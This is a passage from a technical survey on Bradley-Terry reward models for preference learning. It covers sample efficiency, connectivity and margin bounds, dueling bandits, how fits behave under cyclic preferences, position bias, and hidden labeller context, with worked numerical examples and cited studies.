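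The Bradley-Terry model needs fewer comparisons than a table with a separate entry for each pair, and the gap widens as the number of responses, K, grows. According to Fang and colleagues, maximum likelihood recovers all K scores from randomly chosen pairs once the number of comparisons is of order K·log K. For 1,000 responses, K·log K is about 7,000, while the table has 499,500 entries, each of which needs labels.

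Reward modelling has far less data per response than public chatbot leaderboards have per model (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024, *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*). One leaderboard had 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models, or more than 26,000 per model. In a typical preference dataset, each response appears in one comparison, so N responses come with N/2 labels. Fitting a separate score for each response would then be useless, because the best fit sends every winner's score to plus infinity and every loser's to minus infinity.

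The network solves this by computing scores from features of the text, so that all responses share its parameters. Statisticians have done the same for sports teams since the 1970s, to rate teams that have not yet played. The model no longer has K − 1 parameters, but it still assumes that every prediction is a difference of two scores. The network also processes each response only once, so ranking ten candidates takes 10 passes, compared with 90 for an antisymmetric pairwise network that processes every pair in both orders.

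### Margin and connectivity

Even when the Bradley-Terry model is correct, some datasets identify the scores much better than others. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) traces the difference to two quantities.

The margin is the true score gap between two responses. The fitted scores rank a pair correctly whenever the error in the estimated gap is smaller than the margin, so rough estimates are enough when the margin is wide.

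The other is connectivity, which is the smallest value of a ratio computed for any two score functions in the class. The numerator is the mean squared difference between the two functions' predicted gaps on the labelled pairs. The denominator is the variance of the difference between their scores on the test responses. Connectivity is low if two functions can agree on almost every labelled pair and still disagree about the test responses.

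For a plain list of K scores, connectivity is K times the second-smallest eigenvalue of the comparison graph's Laplacian matrix, with each pair weighted by its share of the comparisons. If labellers compare only A with B and B with C, equally often, connectivity is 1.5. Spreading the same number of labels evenly over all three pairs raises it to 3. For ten responses, connectivity is 0.11 if labellers compare only neighbours in a chain and 2.22 if they compare every pair equally often, since errors accumulate along a chain.

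Pukdee and colleagues prove that the mean squared error in the score gaps is at most of order

(complexity of the class + M·√(log(2/δ)/n)) / (connectivity · σ'(2B)),

when all scores lie between −B and B and the class contains the true score function. M is the largest possible log loss. The bound shrinks with √n, more slowly than the least-squares bound on payoffs. They turn it into a bound on ranking accuracy: for any threshold k, accuracy is at least the share of test pairs with a margin above k, minus a term proportional to 1/(k²·connectivity).

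In simulations with 16 items, replacing the true scores with evenly spaced ones in the same order widened the narrowest margins and made the fit rank pairs more accurately, especially with few labels. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but it could also be poor when connectivity was high. Choosing the losing responses to raise connectivity helped only when margins were already wide.

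They also trained a linear score on fixed features from a Llama model, using 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets, and tested every version on UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions.

| Training data | Learned margin | Connectivity (×10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

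SHP does better than the two safety-focused datasets despite its smaller margin, which fits the theory. But there are only four datasets, and the best-performing one comes from the same source as the test data. HH-RLHF also has almost four times the connectivity of PKU-SafeRLHF and a slightly larger margin, yet is slightly less accurate. Connectivity seems useful for spotting a poor match between training and test data, but less useful for choosing between similar datasets.

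### What it costs to recover scores

The factor σ'(2B) in that bound has a simple origin. Labels reveal win probabilities, and the logistic curve is nearly flat at its ends, so a large change in the score gap can have almost no effect on the labels. An error in the win probability becomes an error in the gap that is about 1/σ'(d) times as large, where

1/σ'(d) = 2 + e^d + e^(−d).

| Score gap | Win probability | 1/σ' | Labels for a standard error of 0.5 in the gap |
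|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4 | 16 |
| 2 | 88% | 9.5 | 38 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 57 | 226 |
| 6 | 99.75% | 405 | 1,622 |

At a gap of 6, the weaker response wins about four of 1,622 comparisons, and the estimate of the gap depends entirely on those few wins.

If there are no upsets, the Bradley-Terry estimate of the gap is infinite. Suppose A wins all ten comparisons with B. The total log loss is 1.27 at a gap of 2 and 0.025 at a gap of 6, and it keeps falling as the gap widens. Fang and colleagues give the exact condition for avoiding this, which Lester Ford proved in 1957. A unique finite solution exists if and only if, for every way of splitting the responses into two groups, some response in each group has beaten one in the other. A free payoff fitted to the same ten labels by least squares is 1, which is probably too high but finite.

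The usual remedy is a penalty on large scores, or equivalently a prior. Adding d²/2 to the loss in the example gives a fitted gap of 1.63, which is a win probability of 84%. A penalty half as strong would allow a larger gap, so the estimate depends as much on the penalty as on the data. Christiano and colleagues assume that labellers answer at random 10% of the time, which has a related effect. It caps predicted probabilities at 95%, so one contrary label cannot produce a very large loss.

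### Choosing opponents to avoid saturation

The flat ends of the curve matter most for an algorithm that picks its own comparisons. *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Li, Zhao and Gu, 2024) lists several algorithms, including its own, whose regret over T rounds is of order m√T when scores are linear in m features. In the worst case, no algorithm can improve on this by more than constant and logarithmic factors. But most such results treat the range of scores as fixed, and the constant can include a factor of 1/σ'(2B), which grows like e^(2B).

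Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation*, remove this factor from the part of the bound that grows with √T. They still assume that the Bradley-Terry model holds and that the class contains the true score function. In each round their algorithm, SI-CDB, does the following:

1. Fit scores r₁ to all past labels by maximum likelihood, and pick the response a with the highest score.
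2. Collect every score function whose total log loss on past labels is within a set tolerance of the minimum.
3. Choose an opponent b and one of these plausible functions, r, to maximise r₁(b) + 2·{[r(b) − r(a)] − [r₁(b) − r₁(a)]}.
4. Ask a labeller to compare a with b, and add the label to the data.

The expression in step 3 gives higher scores to opponents that already look good and to opponents that might be better relative to a than the current fit suggests. An obviously bad response scores low on both criteria, and the outcome of a comparison with it would be predictable anyway.

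The regret of a round is the shortfall of a from the best response plus the shortfall of b. When the true function is among the plausible ones, as it almost always is, the rule in step 3 guarantees that this regret is at most e₁ + 2e₂, where e₁ and e₂ are the errors of r₁ and of the chosen r in the gap between a and b. If both errors are at most u, the regret is at most 3u. The true gap between a and b cannot exceed the regret, so it is also at most 3u, and the fitted gaps, which differ from it by at most u, are at most 4u. With u = 0.5, all these gaps are at most 2, where 1/σ' is at most about 9.5, even if other responses lie 6 points apart.

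This argument holds only if both responses are good. If only a were good, b could still be so bad that the label would be uninformative. Keeping b's shortfall small is therefore useful even if the algorithm will deploy only a.

In the remaining rounds at least one error exceeds u. The factor 1/σ'(2B) enters the bound on how many such rounds there are, but for linear scores their number grows only logarithmically with T. The total regret is then, up to constants and logarithms,

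m·√(BT) + m²B²/σ'(2B)².

The second term is exponential in B, and it is squared. With 10 features and B = 3, it is about 150 million. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the first term overtakes it only after about 7 × 10¹³ comparisons, far more than anyone will collect. With B = 1, this happens after about 800,000. These are upper limits, so an actual run may do much better, but when scores are widely spread the bound is of little use for any realistic number of labels.

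For linear scores, an algorithm from 2025 had already removed the exponential factor from the leading term, but that term contained a factor of B^(3/2), compared with √B for Zhang, Li and colleagues. Their main advance is to cover general classes of score functions. Their method is computationally demanding because each round requires an exact maximum-likelihood fit and a joint search over opponents and plausible functions. For neural networks, they suggest approximations that the guarantee does not cover.

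### Stopping at win probabilities

The factor 1/σ' enters only when win probabilities are converted into scores, so an alternative is to skip the conversion. The expected excess log loss is a KL divergence, and the squared error in the win probability is at most half of it, whatever the score gap. The error bound for least squares on payoffs also contains no B, because payoffs always lie between −1 and 1.

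Whether the lost precision matters depends on the opponent. Against a response with score 0, responses with scores of 6 and 8 win 99.75% and 99.97% of the time, so they perform practically the same, and comparisons with such a weak opponent can barely separate them. Comparisons with a stronger opponent can, since the response with score 8 wins 88% of the time against the one with score 6.

*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) builds an algorithm on this idea. The algorithm first measures regret in win probability against a fixed set of opponents, which involves no exponential factor. It then replaces the opponents with better ones and repeats. Finally, it converts the result into a guarantee about scores that depends only polynomially on their range. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) says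 a line of later work has taken this approach. The guarantee still relies on the Bradley-Terry model, because without it there would be no true scores to convert to.

### Scores from neural networks, and a classifier instead

Most of these results concern general classes. Sun and colleagues derive an error rate for the kind of network that reward models use, a multilayer perceptron that computes a score from a text embedding of m numbers. They assume that the true score is a smooth function of the embedding, that near-certain comparisons are rare, and that training gets close to the best possible fit. The KL error, capped so that it cannot become infinite, then shrinks at least as fast as

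n^(−s/(s + m)), times log² n,

where s is larger for smoother score functions and rarer near-certain comparisons.

The theorem shows that the network's win probabilities converge to the true ones, but convergence slows quickly as the embedding gets larger. With s = 4, using a thousand times more labels reduces the power term by a factor of 7 when m = 10, but by less than 3% when m = 1,000. Real reward models learn faster than that, presumably because preferences depend on far fewer dimensions than the embedding has.

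Sun and colleagues divide by p(1 − p), the same factor as before, to get from win probabilities to score gaps, and conclude that labellers should compare responses with similar scores. This is only partly right, because pairs can be too close as well as too far apart. Suppose the score is θ times a single feature. A comparison of responses that differ by x in that feature then carries information x²·σ'(θx) about θ, which is zero for identical responses and peaks at a score gap of 2.4, where the better response wins about 92% of the time.

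Their experiments also support using pairs with more contrast. They ran over 12,000 training set-ups with six base models and two main datasets, using an existing reward model in place of human labellers. They tested each trained scorer by having it pick the best of 500 responses. Scorers trained on pairs from different prompts did better than those trained on pairs from the same prompt, and the gain was greatest when responses to the same prompt were very similar. It is doubtful that people could supply such labels. A reward model can compare a recipe with a proof by scoring each one, but a person would have to decide what the comparison means.

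Picking the best of 500 responses requires the right order but not the right gaps between scores. Sun and colleagues therefore propose a simpler method that trains on individual responses instead of score differences. It labels each response 1 if it won and 0 if it lost, trains any standard classifier to predict the label, and uses the classifier's log-odds as the score. The classifier estimates a response's chance of beating an average opponent in the data. For A in the running table, with B and C as equally frequent opponents, this is (0.80 + 0.45)/2 = 0.625. The estimate depends on who the opponents were. A mediocre response that labellers compared only with bad ones gets a high score, which a Bradley-Terry fit would correct if the same opponents also appeared in other comparisons.

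In most of the experiments, the classifiers did better than Bradley-Terry networks of the same type. Their advantage was clearest with noisy labels, but the Bradley-Terry networks did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong. Human labels are probably noisier than that, since InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time. The simulated labels, however, followed the logistic formula exactly, so errors became rarer as the score gap widened. The Bradley-Terry model was therefore true by construction, and the assumption of transitive preferences cannot explain why it often did worse.

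## What a Bradley-Terry fit returns when preferences are non-transitive

A Bradley-Terry fit returns a score for every response, even if no scores can reproduce the preferences. When the preferences form a cycle, the scores are a compromise between conflicting comparisons. Which response scores highest can then depend on how often labellers compared each pair.

### The triangle condition

Write ℓ(a,b) for the log-odds that a beats b, leaving out the prompt. Under the Bradley-Terry model ℓ(a,b) = r(a) − r(b), so the scores cancel around any three responses:

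ℓ(a,b) + ℓ(b,c) + ℓ(c,a) = 0.

The converse also holds, provided no win probability is 0 or 1. If we fix any response c and score every response a as r(a) = ℓ(a,c), so that c itself scores 0, the triangle condition gives ℓ(a,b) = r(a) − r(b) for every pair. The triangle condition is Good's rule about multiplying odds, written in logarithms. For K responses, (K−1)(K−2)/2 of the triangle equations are independent, so ten responses have to satisfy 36 of them. In the running table, the sum is 1.386 + 0.405 + 0.201 = 1.992 instead of 0, so the condition fails.

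A cycle always breaks the condition, because all three terms have the same sign. But transitive preferences can break it too. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa, 2026) distinguishes three levels of transitivity. Weak transitivity is the kind defined earlier. If a beats b and b beats c, moderate transitivity also requires a's win rate against c to be at least the smaller of the other two win rates, and strong transitivity requires it to be at least the larger. Even strongly transitive preferences may not fit a Bradley-Terry model. If a beats b 80% of the time and b beats c 80% of the time, Good's rule requires a to beat c 94% of the time. A true rate of 90% is strongly transitive, but the sum around the triangle is 0.58 instead of 0.

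That violation is harmless, but others change the ranking. Suppose response D beats both E and F 55% of the time, and E beats F 95% of the time. These preferences are transitive, with D at the top, but a Bradley-Terry fit with equal numbers of comparisons per pair ranks E first and gives it a 61% chance of beating D. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) describes a similar example with three players.

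### Independently drawn winners and losers

Pukdee and colleagues connect the condition to the way a dataset comes about. Suppose that for each prompt the winning response comes from one distribution, p₊, and the losing response comes independently from another, p₋. The data then contain "a beat b" in proportion to p₊(a)·p₋(b), and "b beat a" in proportion to p₊(b)·p₋(a). The odds of a over b are the ratio of the two:

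[p₊(a)/p₋(a)] / [p₊(b)/p₋(b)].

This is a Bradley-Terry model in which each item's score is log(p₊/p₋), where p₊ is the item's share of winners and p₋ is its share of losers. If A makes up 50% of winners and 20% of losers, and B makes up 30% of each, then the model's odds that A beats B are 2.5 to 1.

Conversely, if the win probabilities fit a Bradley-Terry model, then some dataset with independently drawn winners and losers has the same win probabilities, but the winners and losers in the actual dataset need not be independent. Suppose labellers compare A only with B, and C only with D. Knowing the winner then reveals the loser, so the two are far from independent. Bradley-Terry scores can still match both win rates, because the data contain no triangle.

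A developer can satisfy the independence condition by design, for example by pairing a strong model's answer with a weak model's and recording the strong model's as the winner. A Bradley-Terry model can represent such data exactly, even if people's own preferences among the same answers would form a cycle. A good fit then reflects only how the developer built the pairs, not human preferences. Independence usually fails when the winner is an edited version of the loser. Pukdee and colleagues treat this as a warning sign, but because the converse is weaker, it does not prove that the model is wrong.

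### The closest Bradley-Terry model

When no scores match the preferences, maximum likelihood finds the closest ones in a particular sense. Since the penalty for a wrong prediction under log loss is a KL divergence, Pukdee and colleagues prove that, with unlimited labels, the fit minimises

Σ w(a,b) · KL(P(a,b) ‖ σ(r(a) − r(b))),

where the sum runs over pairs and w(a,b) is each pair's share of the comparisons. The fit is therefore a KL projection: the Bradley-Terry model with the smallest average KL divergence from the true win probabilities, with frequently compared pairs counting for more.

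They tested this by altering a set of Bradley-Terry preferences so that no scores could match them, without changing the closest-fitting scores. Networks trained on 131,072 comparisons recovered those scores about equally well from both datasets, with root-mean-square errors of 0.098 for the original preferences and 0.073 for the altered ones. But the average error in the win probabilities was 2.8 percentage points for the original preferences and 6.6 for the altered ones. Convergence of the scores as the data grow is therefore not evidence that the model fits.

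The projection treats a cycle in a simple way. Each response's predicted wins still have to equal its actual wins. In a triangle each response has only two opponents, so its errors against them, weighted by each pair's share of the comparisons, have to cancel. Let e be the true win probability minus the predicted one. Then

w(A,B)·e(A,B) = w(B,C)·e(B,C) = w(C,A)·e(C,A).

When every pair is compared equally often, the fit subtracts 0.151 from each of 0.80, 0.60 and 0.55, the amount that makes the log-odds of the fitted probabilities add up to zero. The fitted probabilities are 0.649 for A over B, 0.449 for B over C and 0.399 for C over A, so the fit gets the preferred option wrong in the last two pairs.

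With unequal comparisons, the rarest pair takes the largest error, and the ranking changes:

| Share of comparisons (A–B, B–C, C–A) | Scores of A, B, C | Order | Predicted wins: A over B, B over C, C over A |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 0.34, −0.27, −0.07 | A, C, B | 65%, 45%, 40% |
| 10%, 45%, 45% | 0.01, 0.06, −0.07 | B, A, C | 49%, 53%, 48% |
| 49%, 2%, 49% | 0.38, −0.90, 0.52 | C, A, B | 78%, 19%, 53% |
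| True preferences | none | cycle | 80%, 60%, 55% |

Each response ranks first in one of the designs, although the labellers' preferences are the same in all three. These results assume unlimited data, so collecting more labels in the same proportions would only make the developer more confident in the ranking.

A tabular model with a free payoff for each pair has the same target payoffs in every row, namely 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The share of labels each pair receives affects only the precision of the estimates. If B–C receives 2% of 50,000 labels, or 1,000, the standard error of its payoff is 0.031, which is small enough to show that B beats C. If a pairwise network cannot match every pair, its target can change between rows, because its best fit also depends on which pairs are common.

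Maximum likelihood is one way to pick the closest scores. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) instead defines Bradley-Terry scores as the least-squares fit to the log-odds, with every pair weighted equally. Each score is then the response's average log-odds against all responses, counting its log-odds against itself as zero. In the running table, this gives 0.40 for A, −0.07 for C and −0.33 for B, however the comparisons are divided among the pairs. Okahara and colleagues point out that maximum likelihood on win-loss labels does not recover these scores, even with a balanced design.

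Maximum likelihood and averaging the log-odds can also produce different rankings. Suppose a beats c 99% of the time, b beats c 90% of the time, and b beats a 55% of the time. If each pair is compared equally often, maximum likelihood puts b narrowly ahead of a, while averaging the log-odds puts a well ahead of b because a beats c almost every time.

### Borda scores and the choice of opponents

Under some conditions, the maximum-likelihood fit ranks responses by their Borda scores. A response's Borda score is its average win probability against opponents drawn from a stated distribution D. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof, which assumes that both responses in each comparison are drawn independently from D and that the model can assign any score to each response.

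Matching predicted wins to actual wins then means that, for every response a,

Borda(a) = average over z drawn from D of σ(r(a) − r(z)).

The right-hand side depends on a only through r(a) and increases with r(a). One response therefore has a higher fitted score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score, whether or not preferences are transitive.

Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to Zermelo, who assumed the Bradley-Terry model was true. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, applied the result to RLHF for pairs drawn uniformly at random. They added a penalty on large scores, which leaves the order unchanged. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) proves the result again for equal numbers of comparisons and warns that it may fail when the numbers differ.

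With equal comparisons, the Borda scores in the running table are 0.625 for A, 0.475 for C and 0.40 for B, counting only the other two responses as opponents. This matches the order in the first row. The theorem also explains the other rows. Drawing C 69% of the time and A and B 15% each, and discarding pairs that contain the same response twice, would give the shares in the second row. Most opponents are then C, so B comes first because it beats C 60% of the time, while A beats C only 45% of the time. The third row corresponds to drawing A 92% of the time, so C comes first because it is the only response that usually beats A.

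By the same reasoning, the fit can misrank options even when preferences are transitive. Suppose D beats both E and F with probability γ, and E beats F with probability δ. With equal comparisons, D's expected wins are 2γ and E's are 1 − γ + δ. The fit therefore puts E first whenever δ is above 3γ − 1. If γ is 55%, this threshold is 65%.

Near-duplicate responses can change the ranking even if labellers compare every pair equally often. Halpern and colleagues consider this a particular risk with language models, which often produce the same answer in many wordings. Suppose we add four paraphrases of C, so that there are five versions that are even with one another and have the same win rates against A and B as the original. A's expected wins are then 0.80 + 5 × 0.45 = 3.05 and B's are 0.20 + 5 × 0.60 = 3.20, and B moves from last place to first.

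With more than three responses, the share of comparisons each pair receives may not match independent draws from any single distribution, and the Borda result then does not apply. Suppose ten responses form a chain in which each beats the one before it 55% of the time, and almost all comparisons are between neighbours. The fit predicts that the last response would beat the first 86% of the time, even if the first would in fact win most of their direct comparisons. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) proves a stronger result using a dataset dominated by neighbouring pairs. As the chain in that dataset grows, the average utility of the response with the highest fitted reward approaches zero, although another response has an average utility of one third.

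Some developers take a majority vote on each pair before fitting and record only the winner. Halpern and colleagues note that the fit then ranks responses by how many majority contests they win, a voting method called the Copeland rule. In the running table each response wins one contest, so if every pair is compared equally often, all three get the same score, and the scores no longer reflect the difference between 80% and 55%. But for D, E and F, the majority vote restores the correct order, though the scores need a penalty to stay finite because D never loses.

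### The error that more labels cannot remove

The earlier error bound for least squares, like that of Zhang and colleagues, assumed realizability. Without it, let h* be the function in G closest to g in mean square over the sampled pairs, and let

α = E[(h* − g)²]

be its approximation error. Most of the earlier proof still works, and with high probability

R(h) ≤ 2D̄(h) + 112L/(3n) for every h in G,

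where R(h) is the mean squared error of h and D̄(h) its average excess loss on the data. Only the last step needed realizability, because it compared ĝ with g itself. The comparison is now with h*. Since ĝ has the smallest training loss in G, D̄(ĝ) ≤ D̄(h*).

It remains to show that h* does not do unusually badly on the sample. Applying Bernstein's inequality to h* in the other direction gives

D̄(h*) ≤ α + √(32αL/n) + 8L/(3n) ≤ 1.5α + 56L/(3n).

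Substituting this into the first inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ,

E[(ĝ − g)²] ≤ 3α + (224/3)·L/n, where L = log((|G| + 1)/δ).

For a million functions, 50,000 labels and δ = 0.05, the second term is 0.025. It shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but the first term does not shrink as n grows. The factor of 3 in the first term comes from the way the proof splits the square root. A different split gives 1.22α + 184L/n, and the factor can be brought arbitrarily close to 1 by making the second term larger. With unlimited data, the error of least squares is α.

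For score models on the running table, α can be computed directly. With equal numbers of comparisons per pair, the scores that minimise squared loss are 0.33 for A, −0.07 for C and −0.26 for B, almost the same as with log loss. Their mean squared payoff error is 0.091, and the error of the log-loss scores rounds to the same value. Predicting that every pair is even gives 0.137, so the best possible scores remove only a third of that error. A free payoff table has α = 0, so the remaining error comes from restricting payoffs to score differences, and switching from log loss to squared loss does not remove it.

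The floor α can be low even when the fit is badly wrong about one pair, because α is an average over the sampled pairs. When B–C makes up 2% of the data, the mean squared payoff error of the Bradley-Terry fit is only 0.014, much lower than when every pair is compared equally often. But the fit gives B a payoff of −0.61 against C, when the true payoff is 0.2. Held-out comparisons from the same source would barely reveal this mistake, because they would also contain few B–C pairs.

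Pukdee and colleagues prove a related bound for the case where true scores exist but the class of score functions is too small to contain them. Their bound on the score gaps includes the approximation error, measured in win probabilities, divided by the connectivity and by σ'(2B)². When scores lie between −1 and 1, dividing by σ'(2B)² alone multiplies the approximation error by about 90. The bound does not cover cyclic preferences, because they have no true scores.

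### The case for fitting scores anyway

No ranking can satisfy every pairwise preference in a cycle, and the Borda order is a reasonable compromise. It favours responses that do well against all the others overall over those that win one particular comparison. Halpern and colleagues describe it as rewarding broad acceptability, and mention the classic criticism that it can favour bland answers over distinctive ones that divide opinion. A Bradley-Terry fit is guaranteed to return this order only when scores are freely adjustable and comparisons are balanced, so a reward network that shares parameters across responses may not preserve it. The proof also relies on log loss, since squared loss adds a factor of σ'(d) to the equation for each score.

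Small violations of the model also cause only small errors. For three win rates of 80%, 80% and 90%, a Bradley-Terry fit with equal numbers of comparisons per pair predicts 77.6%, 77.6% and 92.4%. Each prediction is off by about 2.4 percentage points, and all three favor the right response. When all pairs are close to even, the error on each is roughly one-twelfth of the sum of the log-odds around the triangle. A cycle with win rates of 55%, 52% and 51% has a sum of 0.32, and the fit misses each rate by about 2.7 points. It predicts the wrong winner for the two closest pairs, but a developer who picks the top-scoring response gets one that loses to its strongest rival only 51% of the time.

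With few labels, a slightly wrong model can predict better than a correct one because it has fewer parameters to estimate. In the 80–80–90 example, a large-sample approximation gives the score model a smaller mean squared error in win probability than the free table up to about 70 labels per pair. For the running table, the switch comes at about three labels per pair because the cycle is much larger. Most preference datasets have about one label per pair, but there the practical alternative to a score network is a pairwise network, which also shares its parameters, rather than a free table.

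*Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) finds that results in many game datasets deviate significantly from the Bradley-Terry model, and that how well ratings predict results depends strongly on how sparse the data are. It explains this dependence as a trade-off between error from misspecification and error made while learning the ratings. A statistical test that rejects the model is therefore not enough to decide whether to use it, since with enough data even a harmless violation becomes significant.

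A developer can also get a ranking without assuming a Bradley-Terry model. Frauen and colleagues target the Borda score directly, which involves estimating the win probabilities with any flexible method and then averaging them over a chosen set of opponents. This requires every relevant pair to have some chance of being labeled, but the chances need not be equal. For the running table, with the other two responses as equally likely opponents, the target order is A, C, B in all three designs.

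## When preferences depend on context

A labeller's choice between two responses can depend on more than the two responses. The prompt matters, and so can the display order, the labeller's tastes and instructions, and any other responses on the screen. A payoff function g(x,a,b) has no inputs for most of these. Write c for everything that affects a comparison but is missing from the inputs, and g(x,a,b,c) for the average label at a fixed c. Least squares then estimates

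g(x,a,b) = average of g(x,a,b,c) over the values of c that accompany (x,a,b) in the data.

The realizable error bound still applies to this average if the function class contains it. Otherwise the error has the floor described in the previous section. The average can change if people label under different conditions.

Problems can arise even earlier if c differs from pair to pair. Suppose half the labellers rank the responses A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A. With labellers assigned to pairs at random, every payoff is 0. But if the first half label only A–B and B–C, and the second half label only C–A, the assignment alone produces the strongest possible cycle: A always beats B, B always beats C and C always beats A.

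### Context in the input

Preferences that depend on context cause no problem when the function's input includes that context. Labellers may prefer a one-line answer when a child asks about gravity and a derivation when a physics student does. The payoff between the same two responses then changes sign with the prompt x, and both g(x,a,b) and a score r(x,a) can represent this. Developers can also add other recorded facts to the input, such as the user's language or the purpose of the comparison.

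If the mix of prompts later changes, the true function stays the same and only the accuracy of the estimate suffers. Suppose one kind of prompt makes up 5% of the labelled data and 50% of later use, with nothing else changed. The mean squared error can grow at most tenfold, for example from 0.0126 to 0.126. There is no guarantee of accuracy for kinds of prompt that never appeared in the data.

An AI judge's choices can depend heavily on a setting that the data don't record. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) collected 1.2 million pairwise choices from five language models, placing the same questions inside different tasks, such as writing a news article, a Reddit post or a video script. In one experiment, the models chose between countries on traits such as culture or life expectancy. Changing the task significantly shifted the choices in 37% of 300 tests,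 compared with about 5% expected by chance. In another, the rates at which models traded one outcome for another, such as lives in one region for lives in another, changed by a median factor of 2.47, although the broad order of outcomes stayed the same. A payoff function trained on a judge's answers to bare questions may therefore predict its choices poorly inside a task. Varying the task during labelling and adding it to x makes it ordinary observed context.

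### Presentation order

Suppose labellers have no preference between A and B, but appearing first raises a response's payoff by 0.2. Whichever response comes first then wins 60% of the time. A function that takes the responses in display order would have to return 0.2 for both (A,B) and (B,A), which violates antisymmetry. An antisymmetric function that ignores display order settles on an average. If A appears first in 80% of the comparisons, its estimated payoff is

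0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × (−0.2) = 0.12.

More generally, if the position effect is p and a appears first in a share f of its comparisons with b, the estimate converges to g + p(2f − 1). More labels do not remove the bias, but randomising the order does, because it makes f one half.

A bias of 0.12 is enough to hide the cycle in the running table. C's true payoff against A is 0.1, so if A appears first in 80% of their comparisons, A's estimated payoff against C is 0.02. The same bias can also create a cycle. If labellers are indifferent between all three responses, but 80% of comparisons show A before B, B before C and C before A, the estimated payoffs of A against B, B against C and C against A are all 0.12.

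A developer who has recorded the display order can also correct for it afterwards by fitting h(x,a,b) + p·s, where s is 1 if a appeared first and −1 if b did, and estimating h and p together. This works even if one order is more common than the other, but it fails if a always came first, because the data then determine only h + p. The method also assumes that the position effect is the same for every pair. If the effect is larger for close calls, the developer needs data in both orders for each kind of pair.

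AI judges can answer every question in both orders. About 80% of the trials in the experiment with countries gave the same answer in both orders, and Trhlik and colleagues used only those in their significance test, to keep it conservative. Dropping the inconsistent answers would bias payoff estimates, however. Suppose a judge has no position bias and prefers A 60% of the time, independently in each order. It picks A twice with probability 0.36 and B twice with probability 0.16, so among consistent answers A wins 69% of the time and the payoff appears to be 0.38 instead of 0.2. Counting each inconsistent pair as a tie gives 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.2, the correct value.

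A randomised design estimates the payoff averaged over both orders. This average does not predict choices in a product that always shows its newest answer first, because the newest answer's payoff there is g + p.

### Who labels, and for what purpose

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the labels but is not an input to the model. The labeller's identity is the most familiar case, and the four groups behind the running table already showed that people with consistent rankings can produce a cycle together. Three equally large groups are enough:

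| Group's ranking | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A | B | A |
| B, C, A | B | B | C |
| C, A, B | A | C | C |
| Share preferring the first | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Each payoff is 1/3, so the preferences form a cycle. This is the Condorcet paradox, known in voting theory since the eighteenth century. A pairwise payoff function represents these average preferences exactly. If the group were also an input, the payoffs would give a consistent ranking for each group.

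The cycle lasts only while each group makes up less than half of the labellers. If the group that ranks A over B over C grows to 60% and the others shrink to 20% each, A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 80% of the time, and A beats C 60% of the time. Replacing a share s of the labellers changes any payoff by at most 2s. In the running table, replacing 5% of them could therefore eliminate C's lead over A.

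A cycle can also arise within one person's preferences. Makhijani and Ugander (2018), in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, model a comparison as a majority vote among several scores. Suppose a labeller ranks three responses, best first, as A, B, C for accuracy; B, C, A for tone; and C, A, B for brevity, and picks whichever response wins on two of the three criteria. This labeller always prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, so recording who gave each label would not remove the cycle.

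The criterion people used to label the data can also be hidden. In the HH-RLHF dataset, for example, people judged some comparisons on helpfulness and others on harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained score models on each part and on both together. They then measured how often each model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer.

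| Labels used for training | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, ranked by low-end score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last row comes from a model that predicts a distribution of scores for each response. Ranking responses by the bottom 1% of that distribution penalises those on which the two purposes conflict. This penalty accounts for the improvement, since the same model preferred the harmful answer 32.1% of the time when it ranked responses by average score. When a dataset records the purpose, as HH-RLHF does, a developer can fit one function for each purpose and decide openly how to combine them. A payoff function trained on the mixed labels would average the purposes, as the scores do.

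Averaging also loses the strength of each group's preferences. In an example from the same work, a chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most users are well off and slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, while the rest badly need the information. If 80% of users are in the first group, the payoff for mentioning the grant is −0.6, however much the others would gain. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always rank responses by average utility from such comparisons, even with unlimited labels.

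Later work disagrees about how much this matters. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, argue that average utility is the right target when one model serves several types of user. Comparisons within one type determine its scores only up to an added constant, and under mild conditions a weighted sum of the types' scores is the only combination whose ranking doesn't depend on those constants. Estimating that sum requires some information about who gave which label, and they show that a second label from the same user is enough for a partial correction. But average utility gives great influence to whoever has the most extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous. A payoff function avoids this by giving every labeller the same weight, but it ignores how much each one cares.

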